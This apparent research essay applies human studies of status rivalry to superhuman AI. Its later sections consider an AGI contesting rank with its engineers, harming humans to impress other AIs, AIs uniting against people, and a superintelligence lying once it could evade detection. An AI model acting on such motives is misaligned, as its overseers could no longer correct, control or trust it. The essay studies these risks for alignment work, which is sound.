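The Go player Lee Sedol's case is harder to explain. In 2016 he lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. When he retired in 2019, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. By then the best programs were far stronger than any human player, yet Lee still compared himself with them and felt that being the best human was not enough.

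Lee Sedol seems to have wanted to be first among all players, including machines, while a modern chess champion is apparently content to be first among humans. Lee may have had other reasons to stop. He was 36 and had been in a dispute with the Korean professional association, and most other Go professionals kept playing. Still, his explanation shows that a person can keep comparing himself with a machine after it has become unbeatable.

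The chess rankings are limited evidence about instinct, because officials decide who may enter a tournament and would have good reason to keep engines out even if every player privately felt humiliated by them. A separate ranking also protects players' prize money and careers. People could likewise rank AIs and humans separately, but an AI might not care only about the ranking it was in.

### Looking from the stronger side

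The workers and chess players were weaker than the machines they left out of their comparisons, whereas a superhuman AI would be stronger than the humans. For someone who keeps losing, deciding that the winner doesn't count is a relief, and in Tesser's model it is one way to reduce the pain of being outdone. The winner has no such pain and, if he enjoys being ahead, gives up some of that enjoyment by deciding that the losers don't count.

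On the other hand, the winner may find the comparison boring, like an adult playing chess against a six-year-old. We can't tell from the human evidence which of these matters more when the gap is very wide.

Clark and Senik found that richer people attach less importance to comparing incomes, which is the closest these studies come to showing how people compare themselves with those below them. By their estimate, a household with ten times the income of another would score only about 0.14 points lower on the seven-point scale. Comparing incomes was also associated with less unhappiness among people above their country's median income than among those below it. But rich people usually have colleagues and friends who are about as rich, so these findings can't show how they would feel if everyone they knew were poor.

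Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 700 points above his opponent gains almost nothing by winning and loses nearly the maximum if beaten. A champion who cared only about his rating would have little reason to play amateurs and would want to avoid any he might lose to. An AI that thought about its standing this way would not need to keep beating humans, but it might try to avoid being tested on anything a human could still win at.

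## Why status conflicts cluster among near-equals

The sociologist Roger Gould argued in *Collision of Wills* (2003) that violence is more likely between friends or social equals than between people whose difference in rank is already clear. He pointed out that much violence begins with something trivial, such as a small debt, a sneer, a parking space or a place in a queue, but in his view the real issue is who will give way.

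A manager and a subordinate both know who gives the orders, so the subordinate can back down without losing any standing he thought he had. Two friends have no agreed ranking. If one jokes at the other's expense, the other can let it pass and appear lower in status, or answer back, which gives the first friend the same choice. As long as neither accepts the lower place, each reply is likely to be harsher than the last.

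Gould applied the idea to murders, blood feuds and revolutions. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Roger V. Gould*, he thought individuals assert their rank by showing courage, and groups by showing that they stick together.

A job title does not always make rank clear. City Journal repeats Gould's example of a boss who is younger than his subordinate, so that the man with the lower job is senior in age. It also describes a study of people of the same sex meeting on a narrow pavement, in which the shorter person gave way 67% of the time, or 75% after the researchers allowed for age. Cattle mostly stop fighting once they have settled their ranks.

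Near-equals might also fight because neither can tell who would win. A man facing someone twice his size gives way because he expects to lose, whatever he thinks about his rank. The same reason would apply to machines with no status drive. Friends also spend more time together than strangers, so they have more to quarrel about. A good test of Gould's idea has to separate unclear rank from these other causes.

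### Crashes in Formula One

Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018) attempted such a test in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*. They used *structural equivalence* as a sign of unclear rank. Two people are structurally equivalent if they have the same relations with the same third parties, like two sergeants who take orders from the same lieutenant and give orders to the same privates. Two racing drivers are structurally equivalent if they have beaten the same rivals and lost to the same rivals.

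The data covered 355 drivers in 732 races from 1970 to 2014. In total, 9,668 pairs of drivers met in at least one race, and counting each pair once for each race they both entered gives 193,395 cases. In 506 of these, about one in 380, the two drivers collided and at least one had to drop out. The researchers excluded pile-ups of more than two cars.

For each point in a season, they counted how often each driver had finished ahead of each of the others. Every driver then had a list of wins over the other drivers and a list of losses to them. To compare drivers *j* and *k*, the researchers took the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of wins and added the distance between the two lists of losses. If the total is d_jk, the similarity of the pair is

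s_jk = 1 − d_jk / max(d)

where max(d) is the largest distance between any two drivers at that point in the season. The most different pair scores 0, and a pair with identical records would score 1.

The odds of ever colliding were about 10.6 times as high for pairs at the top of this scale as for pairs at the bottom. That figure is not adjusted for anything else, including how many races the two drivers had entered together. Similarity still predicted collisions after the researchers controlled for differences in starting position, points, championship rank, age and experience. They also controlled for whether the two drove for the same team, how often each had crashed before, the track, the year and the weather.

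Drivers with similar records are usually about equally fast, so they may crash more simply because they spend more of the race side by side. The study guarded against this mainly by controlling for starting position, which is decided in qualifying sessions. Drivers try to start as far forward as they can, so they do not choose to start beside a particular rival. The study also compared each pair with itself over time. The same two drivers became more likely to collide as their records grew more alike, so the explanation cannot just be that some drivers are always reckless.

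These checks do not remove the problem completely. Two cars that start ten places apart may reach the same corner together an hour later, and this is more likely if they are equally fast. The better evidence against proximity as the whole explanation is that similarity did not matter everywhere. The researchers could detect its effect only:

- among drivers close in age
- among drivers with more points
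- late in the season, once the order among the drivers had become stable
- when the weather was not dangerous

Cars that are close together should also hit each other in the rain. Still, failing to detect an effect in part of the data does not show that it is absent there, and presumably fewer races took place in dangerous weather.

Piezunka and colleagues suggest that drivers of the same age watch each other more closely, and that the public most enjoys comparing the best. Early in a season, a driver can dismiss a rival's similar record as a fluke. In the rain, drivers care more about staying alive, and anyone who hurt another driver in a contest of nerves would badly damage their own reputation.

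The timing of the crashes makes Gould's idea more precise. Rank is least clear at the start of a season, when hardly any drivers have a record, but similarity led to crashes later, when most drivers' ranks were settled and two drivers still shared one.

Some crashes are mistakes, but the researchers say that many come from attempts to intimidate, in which one driver leaves it to the other to avoid the collision. They also quote Fernando Alonso, who thought it important to win the 2005 championship while Michael Schumacher was still racing, because people outside the sport would recognize the achievement. The public was the audience for his rivalry with Schumacher, who was in his reference group.

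Research on teenagers points the same way. In *With friends like these* (2020), Faris, Felmlee and McMillan predicted that pupils who wanted to be popular would pick on their friends, their friends' friends and structurally equivalent schoolmates (those with similar ties to the same people). The results supported this, and time spent near each other did not significantly explain the cruelty between friends.

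### States that get less respect than they expect

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon found a related pattern among governments. In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), he argues that a state mostly cares how it ranks among its peers. He expanded the argument in a book, *Fighting for Status* (2017). Levy, Barnhart and colleagues discuss the book's methods and weaknesses in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (2019), and Renshon replies.

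He begins with records of which states sent diplomats to which others. He measures status by running PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, on these records, so that a diplomat from a high-status state counts for more than one from a low-status state. A second algorithm groups the states into communities by their diplomatic ties. Finally, he compares each state's rank in material power with its status rank in its community. He assumes that states expect their status to match their power, so a state that ranks second in power but sixth in status has a deficit of four places.

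States with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. A state's deficit within its own community predicted conflict better than its deficit in the world as a whole. Fighting also seems to have helped states gain status, since those that started or won conflicts had higher status five and ten years later than before.

Dissatisfied states tended to attack states of roughly equal status, while satisfied states attacked states of lower status. The targets of dissatisfied states were also weaker, relative to the attacker, than those of satisfied states. Renshon's explanation is that a state that wants to rise has to do better than observers expect, and a good way to do that is to beat a state with a high reputation that is no longer very strong.

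Robert Trager, one of the reviewers, points out that this pattern may partly follow from how a dissatisfied state is defined, as one with a lot of power for its status. Even if such a state chose its targets at random, they would tend to have less power and higher status than it does.

Trager also notes that a state whose power grows faster than its diplomatic ties will have a larger status deficit, so the growth in power, rather than the deficit, might lead to war. The measures are also rough. In 1817 they rank Bavaria first in its community and England fifth, two years after the Congress of Vienna, where England had enormous influence and Bavaria barely took part. The algorithm puts each state in only one community, so Prussia counts as a rival of the small German states but not of the great powers it was trying to join. The link between deficits and conflict does not appear before the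 First World War, when governments are supposed to have cared about status most.

If Renshon's results hold up, a dissatisfied state is most likely to target a state close to it in status but not in strength. The difference between status and strength is harder to see among Formula One drivers, because their status depends so much on how well they drive.

### Attacks on those below

Strong states also target states well below them. *Challenges from Below* (Lin, 2021) cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's finding that most wars during past shifts of power were between a rising power and a smaller state. Lin argues that a rising power pays attention to the states below it as well as those above it, because having high status partly means that smaller states defer to it.

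In an automated text analysis of 8,581 statements that China's foreign ministry made between 1978 and 2018, provocations by smaller states led to about 56% of China's complaints about its status, and provocations by the established powers led to the other 44%. Smaller states' provocations led to 70% of the most severe complaints. In 2016, for example, China's foreign minister warned smaller countries to stop bullying and disrespecting China.

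Lin suggests that defiance from smaller states might hurt a rising power because it contradicts the power's view of itself and may lead others to doubt its claims, since a state that cannot get deference from its small neighbours does not look very important. He thinks rising powers are most sensitive to such defiance early on, and worry more about recognition from the established powers later.

Complaints are not attacks, and China may complain about small neighbours because it has many of them and disputes territory with several, or because scolding the Philippines is safer than scolding the United States. Small states are also easier to beat, so a rising power could prefer to fight them without feeling insulted. But if Lin is even partly right, a party that ranks far below another must also defer to it to stay out of its quarrels.

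A state may also attack a neighbour to impress other states. Levy writes that in 1894 Japan went to war with China, its rival in East Asia, mainly to gain recognition as a great power from the Europeans.

Reaching the top does not necessarily satisfy a state either. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the most aggressive states are rising powers that want recognition as great powers and dominant powers that want hegemony. If an AI's status drive resembled the ambitions of a dominant power, the AI could keep fighting after it came first.

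### As an AI overtakes people

These findings suggest that the danger to humans from a brain-like AGI with a status drive would change as it became more capable. Applying them to AI is speculative, because one driver or government differs far less from another than a person would from a superhuman machine.

As long as the AGI was plainly weaker than people and depended on them, its rank would be clear and it would have little to gain from a fight. The risk of conflict should increase as its abilities approached theirs. The AGI might pass people at programming years before it passed them at negotiation, so both sides could reasonably think they deserved to lead.

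Employers could add to the confusion over status. An AGI and a human in the same post would report to the same manager and direct the same assistants, which would make them structurally equivalent even if the AGI worked much faster. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Are You on a Collision Course with a Workplace Rival?*, three of the Formula One researchers warn that abolishing job titles may cause conflict by making status less clear. A company where humans and AGIs worked together with no agreed ranking might have the same problem.

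An AGI might be nearly equal to a person only briefly. On the invented scale of the earlier formula, an AGI gaining 10 points a month would go from 50 points below a person to 50 points above in ten months, and one gaining 100 points a month would do so in one. Since similar drivers crashed mostly after the order had been stable for some time, rivalry might have little time to develop if an AGI overtook people quickly.

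While engineers still had authority over the AGI, it would be unclear who outranked whom, even after the AGI overtook people in ability. The engineers would be in the position of Gould's young boss. Like the states that Renshon's dissatisfied states attack, they would be weaker than the AGI but have at least as much standing. The risky period could therefore last until both sides agreed on their ranks, which might be long after the AGI had become far more capable than any human.

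Humans and an AGI could agree on a ranking without humans giving up their authority. Gould's argument requires a clear ranking that both sides accept, but the stronger side need not be on top. A strong young soldier can obey a frail old general without feeling any need to fight him. If designers could build an AGI that regarded human authority as settled, the gap in ability might not lead to a contest over rank. An AGI that regarded human authority as an open question would be more dangerous, even if it obeyed for now.

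If humans ended up far below the AGI in both ability and authority, they would be least exposed to a contest over rank, but that would not make them safe in general. Research on conflict mostly counts cases where both sides resist, so it can miss harm to those too weak to fight back. Farmers, for example, have few conflicts with their chickens even though the chickens are poorly protected.

The AI's most likely opponents would then be other AIs of nearly the same ability, and their fights could still harm people nearby. AIs that had the same training, took the same tests and worked for the same users would be close to structurally equivalent, and copies of the same AI would be even closer.

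Even near-identical AIs might not fight. Piezunka and colleagues expect the link between similarity and conflict to fail under three conditions, and AIs might meet any of them:

- Competitors can leave or simply try harder. Sprinters have to stay in their own lanes, so they cannot settle a rivalry by colliding. AIs that competed only on separate tasks would be in a similar position.
- Competitors recognise the danger and hold back. A superhuman AI would presumably know Gould's theory, and two of them might agree to settle their ranks with a test that both trusted.
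- Competitors join forces against someone above or below them. This could be the worst outcome for humans, who might be above the AIs in authority or below them in ability.

Lin's argument also suggests that an AGI that expected humans to defer might treat a refusal as an insult, and mind it more if other AIs were watching. If it developed as he thinks rising powers do, it would seek deference from humans first and worry about recognition from stronger AIs later. Its pride could then endanger humans before it had any serious rival among machines.

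An AGI might also attack humans to impress other AIs, as Japan fought China to impress the Europeans. Whether this worked would depend on what the other AIs admired. Japan's victory was impressive because China was a large country with a long-established position. If the other AIs thought any of them could easily beat humans, the AGI would earn little respect for doing so.

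## What status contests cost those who are not in them

An AI that earned no respect by beating humans would have one less reason to harm them. The hope that AIs competing only with one another would leave humans alone rests on this, and it is strongest when humans are complete outsiders. In the formula for weighing rivals, a human with a weight of zero has no effect on an AI's satisfaction, so the AI would not envy people's success, enjoy their failure or gain anything by humiliating them. Byrnes's pessimist expects an AI that craves human admiration to brainwash people into adoring it, but this AI would not.

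Many human status contests don't harm strangers. Two neighbours who compete over their roses don't hurt people in the next street, who may even enjoy walking past. But the neighbours grow their roses on their own land, and the law would stop them if they dug up someone else's land.

If the argument is right, the AIs would lack one motive for harming humans, the wish to outdo them. People could still suffer if the AIs' contest used up something people needed, or if the AIs did not care about them or had a use for them.

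### How much rivals spend on winning

Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, describes a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In its simplest version, *n* equal rivals compete for one prize, which is worth V to whoever wins it. Each rival *i* chooses an amount of effort e_i and gets none of it back. It works like a raffle in which everyone can buy as many tickets as they like. If E is the total effort of all the rivals, the expected payoff of rival *i* is

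V × e_i / E − e_i

One more unit of effort raises the rival's chance of winning by (E − e_i)/E². A rival will keep adding effort until the last unit brings in only what it costs, which happens when V × (E − e_i)/E² = 1. Equal rivals all stop at the same point, so E is *n* times e_i, and the equation gives

e_i = V(n − 1)/n²

for each rival, and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected gain for each |
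|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | V |
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.9V | 0.01V |

Ten rivals competing for the prize together spend nine tenths of its value. Each would be just as likely to win if they all spent a tenth as much, but then any of them could gain by spending a little more.

In a status contest, the prize is first place. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in Tullock's classic model, the share of the prize's value lost to competition does not depend on how big the prize is. AIs that wanted first place twice as much would therefore use twice as many resources competing for it. Suppose first place is worth as much to each AI as a tenth of the world's electricity. Two rivals would use 5% of the world's electricity competing for it, and ten would use 9%. They might use as much again the next year, since the winner would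 have to defend its place.

Rivals spend most when they are well matched, so near-equal AIs, which are the most likely to fight, would also waste the most. If one of two AIs gets ten times as much out of each unit of electricity as the other, they spend only about 0.17V between them, because the weaker one is unlikely to win and the stronger one needs little effort to beat it. Sheremeta reports that laboratory experiments support the predictions that well-matched rivals spend more and that total effort does not fall as rivals join.

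People spend even more than the model predicts. Sheremeta examined 30 experiments with raffle-like contests and found that average effort was 72% above the prediction. At that rate, ten rivals would together spend about one and a half times what the prize was worth. Some of the excess comes from mistakes, which a superhuman AI might avoid. But some people also spent effort in a contest with no prize, just to be the winner, and they tended to spend more than others when there was money to win. An AI with a copied status drive might do the same.

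In the basic model, only the contestants lose anything through their effort. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2022) adds a term *w* for the value of each unit of effort to everyone else, which can be negative. Contestants ignore *w* when they decide how hard to try. If each unit of an AI's effort took land or electricity worth one unit to humans, ten AIs competing for a prize worth V would make humans lose 0.9V, though no human had entered the contest or could win it.

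### Arms races

The economist Robert Frank studies races of this kind among people. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he calls a good *positional* if its value depends heavily on what others have. Most people say they would rather have a house of 3,000 square feet where others have 2,000 than one of 4,000 where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little leisure.

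He compares this to two rival countries that divide their money between weapons and everything else. Being poorer than a rival is unpleasant, but a country that is less well armed could lose its independence, so both keep buying weapons and neither becomes safer. Rival AIs might compete for computing power in the same way, and neglect what they would otherwise have done for humans.

Frank thinks such races happen less because of envy than because many rewards depend on relative position. A family that doesn't keep up with local spending on houses has to send its children to a below-average school. Even AIs without envy or a status drive could therefore end up in an arms race if the leader got more customers or computing power. A status drive would give AIs another reason to race.

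Status contests can also raise prices for people who have no interest in competing. When top earners build bigger houses, the people just below them start to find their own houses too small, and the effect passes down the income scale. Frank reports that the median new American house grew from less than 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. Counties with more unequal earnings also had higher house prices and longer commutes. Cheaper mortgages and other factors may explain part of this. But people who don't care how their house compares with the neighbours' still have to pay local prices, and humans who had to bid against rival AIs for land and electricity would be in the same position with much less money.

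The strongest contestants may not want to stop competing. *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on gap-based status competition, compares the rich to a factory that pollutes a river, because their spending harms those below them. A plan that maximized total welfare could leave the rich worse off than competition does. By analogy, the leading AIs might refuse a limit on competition that helped everyone else.

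Britain and Germany failed to limit their race to build battleships before the First World War. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes the German programme as part of a bid for equality as a global empire. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, planned for two large warships to every three British ones. Britain built faster in response, and raised new taxes even though this led to a constitutional crisis. By the start of the war, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Clear-headed observers in both countries had seen almost at once that Germany would lose, but its naval leaders found this hard to admit.

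The two governments talked repeatedly about a limit, but neither would accept one that put it at a disadvantage. Shipbuilders profited from the race, political parties campaigned on it, and crowds came to watch ship launches. A first-rate navy had become the mark of a strong nation, whatever its military use.

The naval race was about security as well as status, and many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany influenced British policy less than was traditionally thought. Bönker writes that the race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, though the hostility it created helped prepare the way. Belgium was not in the race, but German armies invaded it because it lay on their route into France.

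### Indifference

Being outside people's reference groups does not keep chickens safe. No farmer wants to humiliate a chicken, and nobody gains standing by outdoing one, but people kill more than 70 billion a year because they want cheap meat. Most of those chickens live for only a few weeks, in crowded sheds.

Our treatment of animals is not an exact guide to how an AI would treat us. We farm chickens for food, which an AI would not need from us. We ignore most species, and for most of history we did little harm to those in the deep sea. We look after honeybees because they are useful to us. An indifferent AI could likewise ignore us, or keep us for some service we provided.

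The harm to humans would depend largely on whether the AI wanted something they had. Deep-sea animals were safe from us because they lived where we had no reason to go. Humans live among farmland, rivers and power stations, all of which a superhuman AI might use. Orangutans may be a closer parallel, because plantation owners don't compete with them for status but have planted oil palms where orangutans used to live.

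A status contest would make this danger worse. An AI that needed one data centre for its work could live beside humans indefinitely. If it and a rival each had to have the bigger data centre, no particular size would satisfy either. The harm would also grow with their abilities. People with bulldozers clear far more forest than people with axes did, though they are no more hostile to the animals in it.

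Sympathy could still protect humans from an AI that did not compete with them, but being left out of its reference group would not.

### Lost restraint

Other people's disapproval restrains us only if we care about it. Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward makes us want the people we deal with to like what we are doing. An AI that cared only about other AIs' opinions would have no such reason to consider what humans thought.

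Eighteenth-century English gentlemen promptly paid their gambling debts to one another, which they considered debts of honour, but could leave their tailors unpaid for years. They cared a great deal about their reputations, which a tailor's opinion hardly affected.

Even an AI that cared what humans thought might lose its restraint as it became more powerful. Byrnes has gone back and forth on this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the two sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

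After raising the AI that brainwashes people into admiring it, the pessimist turns to honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He can imagine this because it might happen. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, until the thought of being caught no longer made sense to it and no longer deterred it from lying. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can lead people of comparable power to cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but cannot make a superintelligence treat humans well.

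The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues, and that the observer they imagine can be fictional, even a cartoon character. The pessimist thinks this pride eventually fails without real experiences of approval and exposure. People become unstable when they have no social contact, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if humans need these real experiences, programmers might be able to find out why and build an AGI that doesn't.

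The optimist then considers what Byrnes fears when he is tempted to lie. Byrnes worries about being caught even by someone who wouldn't much mind the lie. Yet it hardly bothers him to contradict people in public when he is sure he is right, though he knows they will think less of him. This makes more sense if he mainly fears failing to be the honest and accurate person he believes himself to be, rather than disapproval. The difference matters for an AI because one that feared only discovery would wait until it had a plan good enough to avoid being caught.

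Byrnes concludes that motives such as pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this is "not automatic" and happens only in a certain kind of setup. He thinks the desire-first route to pride is more promising than the person-first route.

The optimist's evidence is mostly introspection, and he thinks he is more scrupulous than average. He also admits that Lee's power was never absolute. There is more ordinary evidence that kindness can survive a large difference in power. People rescue injured hedgehogs when nobody is watching, even though a hedgehog can't shame them for leaving it. But many of the same people eat chicken, so sincere kindness can still leave out most animals.

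Competition between AIs could also weaken this pride. The pessimist worries that an AGI with some other goal, such as maximising pleasure, might follow society's norms while slowly shifting them towards that goal. The optimist answers that the AGI would notice the shift and disapprove of it. He says human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. This answer is weaker for a society of AIs that compete for one another's admiration. That society might have nobody in charge of its culture either, so its idea of virtue could drift until it no longer included treating humans well.

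### Trophies and targets

Harming outsiders can also raise a contestant's status. Using evidence from the European scramble for Africa, Barnhart (2014), in *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression*, argues that states whose status has been questioned are more willing to assert it through acts of little material or strategic value. Taking land from Africans helped European governments impress one another, though they did not rank themselves against Africans. The governments also wanted African rubber, gold and markets, so status can explain only part of the conquest.

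People outside a status contest can be harmed because one of the rivals is supposed to protect them. During the Hundred Years' War, English armies burned French villages partly to show that the French king could not defend his subjects. If an AI took pride in protecting humans, a rival could embarrass it by harming them, so the AI's affection for humans would put them in more danger.

An AI might also collect human followers to impress other AIs, as medieval lords displayed their retainers, who ate well but had to fight their lord's battles.

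Owners often treat living trophies well, and a hen that wins prizes probably has a better life than one raised for meat. But the judges decide what makes a good specimen, and bulldog breeders have won prizes with dogs whose flat faces make it hard to breathe. If AIs competed over who kept the finest humans, people's lives would depend on what AIs thought a fine human was.

### Contests that help outsiders

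Some status contests leave outsiders better off. Americans paid for the Apollo programme, but people in other countries could enjoy the Moon landing on television for free. According to British Online Archives, President Kennedy saw the landing as a way to reclaim American prestige, and grew increasingly concerned about its cost. Musgrave and Nexon (2018), in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, compare Apollo with the treasure fleets of Ming China, and regard both as costly projects from which the leaders expected no appreciable military or economic benefit. *The Dynamics of Prestige Races* treats races for prestige as a distinct kind of international race. However, the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear missiles at the same time, so a harmless contest does not necessarily replace a dangerous one.

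A 2020 Undark review of Teasel Muir-Harmony's *Operation Moonglow* quotes her account of how foreign opinion changed Apollo's publicity. Polls and reports from abroad showed that foreigners disliked boasts about American greatness, so the US government toned these down and talked about global unity and international participation. Most of these foreigners were not competing to reach the Moon, but they were the audience the United States wanted to impress. Apollo is therefore better evidence that outsiders benefit when contestants want to impress them than that outsiders are safe in general. If AIs wanted to impress only one another, they would not have this reason to adapt to human tastes.

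Patronage can also benefit people who are not competing. Rich families in Renaissance Florence tried to outdo one another with chapels and palaces that visitors still enjoy. But Filippo Strozzi had several buildings demolished to make room for his palace.

Researchers compete to publish a discovery first, and patients can benefit from a new drug whoever wins. Whether outsiders benefit depends on what earns the competitors credit. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century could win reputations and jobs in public problem-solving contests, which gave them a reason to hide their methods. Niccolò Tartaglia kept his solution to cubic equations secret for years. Once scientists got credit for publishing, the same ambition helped spread knowledge.

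Myers looked for a similar benefit in competition for research grants. The 2,640 American professors in his sample expected to spend about seven hours a week raising money, 15% of their working time. Those who planned to spend more time on it did not plan significantly less research, which suggests that writing a proposal is partly research. In an earlier survey, scientists said about 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. These figures are all self-reported, and the professors' answers were forecasts.

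In Myers's simple model, a contest does more good than drawing lots if a unit of effort benefits society more than it burdens the contestant. More rivals are then better, because they increase the total effort. If AIs competed to cure human diseases, humans might want as many competitors as possible.

Humans might fare best if AIs admired each other for treating humans well. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue thinks approval can restrain an agent only if it comes from others of comparable power, which rival AIs would have. They might be able to catch and shame an AI that mistreated people, even if no human could.

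Chickens have gained a little in this way. Their opinions count for nothing among people, but campaigners have shamed companies into giving up eggs from caged hens, and the European Union banned the barest type of battery cage from 2012. Progress has been slow. If humans relied on AIs to treat them well in order to win other AIs' approval, they would have to hope that those AIs rewarded real kindness and not just the appearance of it, though AIs would at least be harder to fool than humans.

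### Inputs, admiration and rights

A contest between AIs would do less harm if it used little that humans needed. Its subject alone would not determine how much it used. Even in a competition to find elegant proofs, the AIs would compete for chips and electricity if more computing power produced better proofs. But if they admired using few resources, as engineers admire a bridge that uses very little steel, an AI that took over a country's power stations to win would lose respect.

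Enforceable rights could change who loses from a status contest. If a unit of effort costs a contestant *c*, each rival in Myers's model puts in V(n − 1)/(cn²) units. If humans owned the land and electricity and could charge for them, doubling the price would halve the amount the AIs used. The AIs' total spending would still be V(n − 1)/n, but much of it would go to humans as rent, so a contest that would otherwise have made people poorer could make them richer. This assumes that the AIs had something humans wanted in exchange. People who owned no land or power stations could still lose, because they would face higher prices and receive no rent.

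The tailor had little standing among gentlemen, but he could take them to court. Chickens have no comparable way to defend themselves. Humans probably could not enforce their rights against a superhuman AI on their own, so they would need help from other AIs. Those AIs might help because the same rules protected their own property, and because an AI that broke its promises to humans might also break its promises to them. If one AI defeated all the others, nobody would be left to enforce the rules against it.

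AIs might also make rules that protect only themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, in which no African ruler took part, the European powers agreed on how to claim territory on the African coast without fighting one another.

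## How current AI systems rank humans, other AIs and themselves

Researchers can begin to test whether AIs would draw a line between themselves and humans, as the European powers did between themselves and Africans at the Berlin Conference, because current language models already interact with people and with one another. These models are not brain-like AGIs, and nobody has built a copy of the human status drive into them. They learn to predict human text, and developers then train them further by rewarding some answers over others. Experiments can show which groupings a model has picked up in training, such as whether it treats a human opponent differently from a machine, but not how a machine that wanted status would behave.

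### A guessing game

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game that economists have studied for three decades. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should say 33. If she expects the others to say 33, she should say 22, and if she expects them to say 22, she should say 15. Players who keep reasoning this way end up at 0. A guess indicates how much reasoning a player expects from the others. People most often guess between about 22 and 33.

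In October 2025, Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game, for a total of 4,200 trials. The opponents were only described in the prompt and did not actually play. Each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you", a phrase that doesn't specify what counts as the same AI.

Twenty-one of the models changed their guess depending on the opponent. Their median guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AIs and 0 against models "like you". Twelve of the 21, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI. The other nine adjusted less. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had medians of 20 against humans, 14.4 against other AIs and 11 against models like itself. The remaining seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, showed no clear pattern or an odd one. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically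 guessed 50 whoever it was playing, and GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0.

Kim concludes that the 21 models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. The results do show that the models distinguish AIs from humans, since all 21 guessed lower against AIs. But their guesses are also about right. If people's guesses average 30, the winning number is 20, and if AIs mostly guess 0, the best guess against them is 0. A model that had learned from the published experiments could guess 20 against people without having a low opinion of them in general.

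There is much less evidence that the models rank themselves above other AIs. Their median guesses against unspecified AIs and against models like themselves differed by only 1.15 points on average, and for most of the 21 models the medians were the same. Average guesses were a little lower against models like themselves for 20 of the 21. GPT-4.1 had one of the larger drops, from 5.1 to 0.9. A model could guess lower in this case without having a high opinion of itself. A player who knows that her opponents reason exactly as she does can infer that they will carry the reasoning as far as she does, which leads her to 0, whereas against unspecified AIs she has to allow for a few weak players who will guess higher.

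Believing that one is more skilled than others is also different from wanting to rank above them. A teacher can expect to out-reason her pupils without wanting to keep them down. Models seem to expect humans to reason less far than AIs do in this game, so if Kim's results bear on rivalry at all, they do so through the similarity hypothesis.

The belief isn't always accurate. *Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields and wins those where they send more than their opponent. Humans systematically beat the strategies that language models submitted, and seem to have treated them much like human strategies. The title of a 2025 study, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (cited in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, 2026), suggests that people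 may expect more of machines in other games.

Kim warns that the wording of the prompts may have influenced the guesses. The prompts told the models to "take a deep breath and think step-by-step", and the comparison between self and other AIs depends entirely on the words "like you". Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with other wordings or with models released in 2026. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models in the same game against records of real people's guesses, but it measures strategic skill, not how models regard different opponents.

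### Deference between models

In a 1972 experiment, Berger and colleagues found that military rank influenced whose opinion people followed in a visual task, though rank has nothing to do with eyesight. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted the design for language models. Two separately running models read the same film review, and each rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model then received a description of its own role and its partner's, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved towards its partner's first rating.

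One of the two was always GPT-4.1 nano. Its partner was either another copy of GPT-4.1 nano or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Barkett ran about 500 trials in each of six conditions:

| Partner | Role of GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 nano deferred | Partner deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Senior | 24% | 59% |
| Its own copy | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
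| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior | 77% | 74% |

The roles made a difference of 35 percentage points between identical copies when the prompt named a "senior expert and team leader" and a "junior trainee" and stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot, Barkett had instead described the models' credentials and expertise, much as studies of people do, and the difference was only 6 points, which could easily be chance. Barkett infers that the models were following an instruction more than responding to a social signal.

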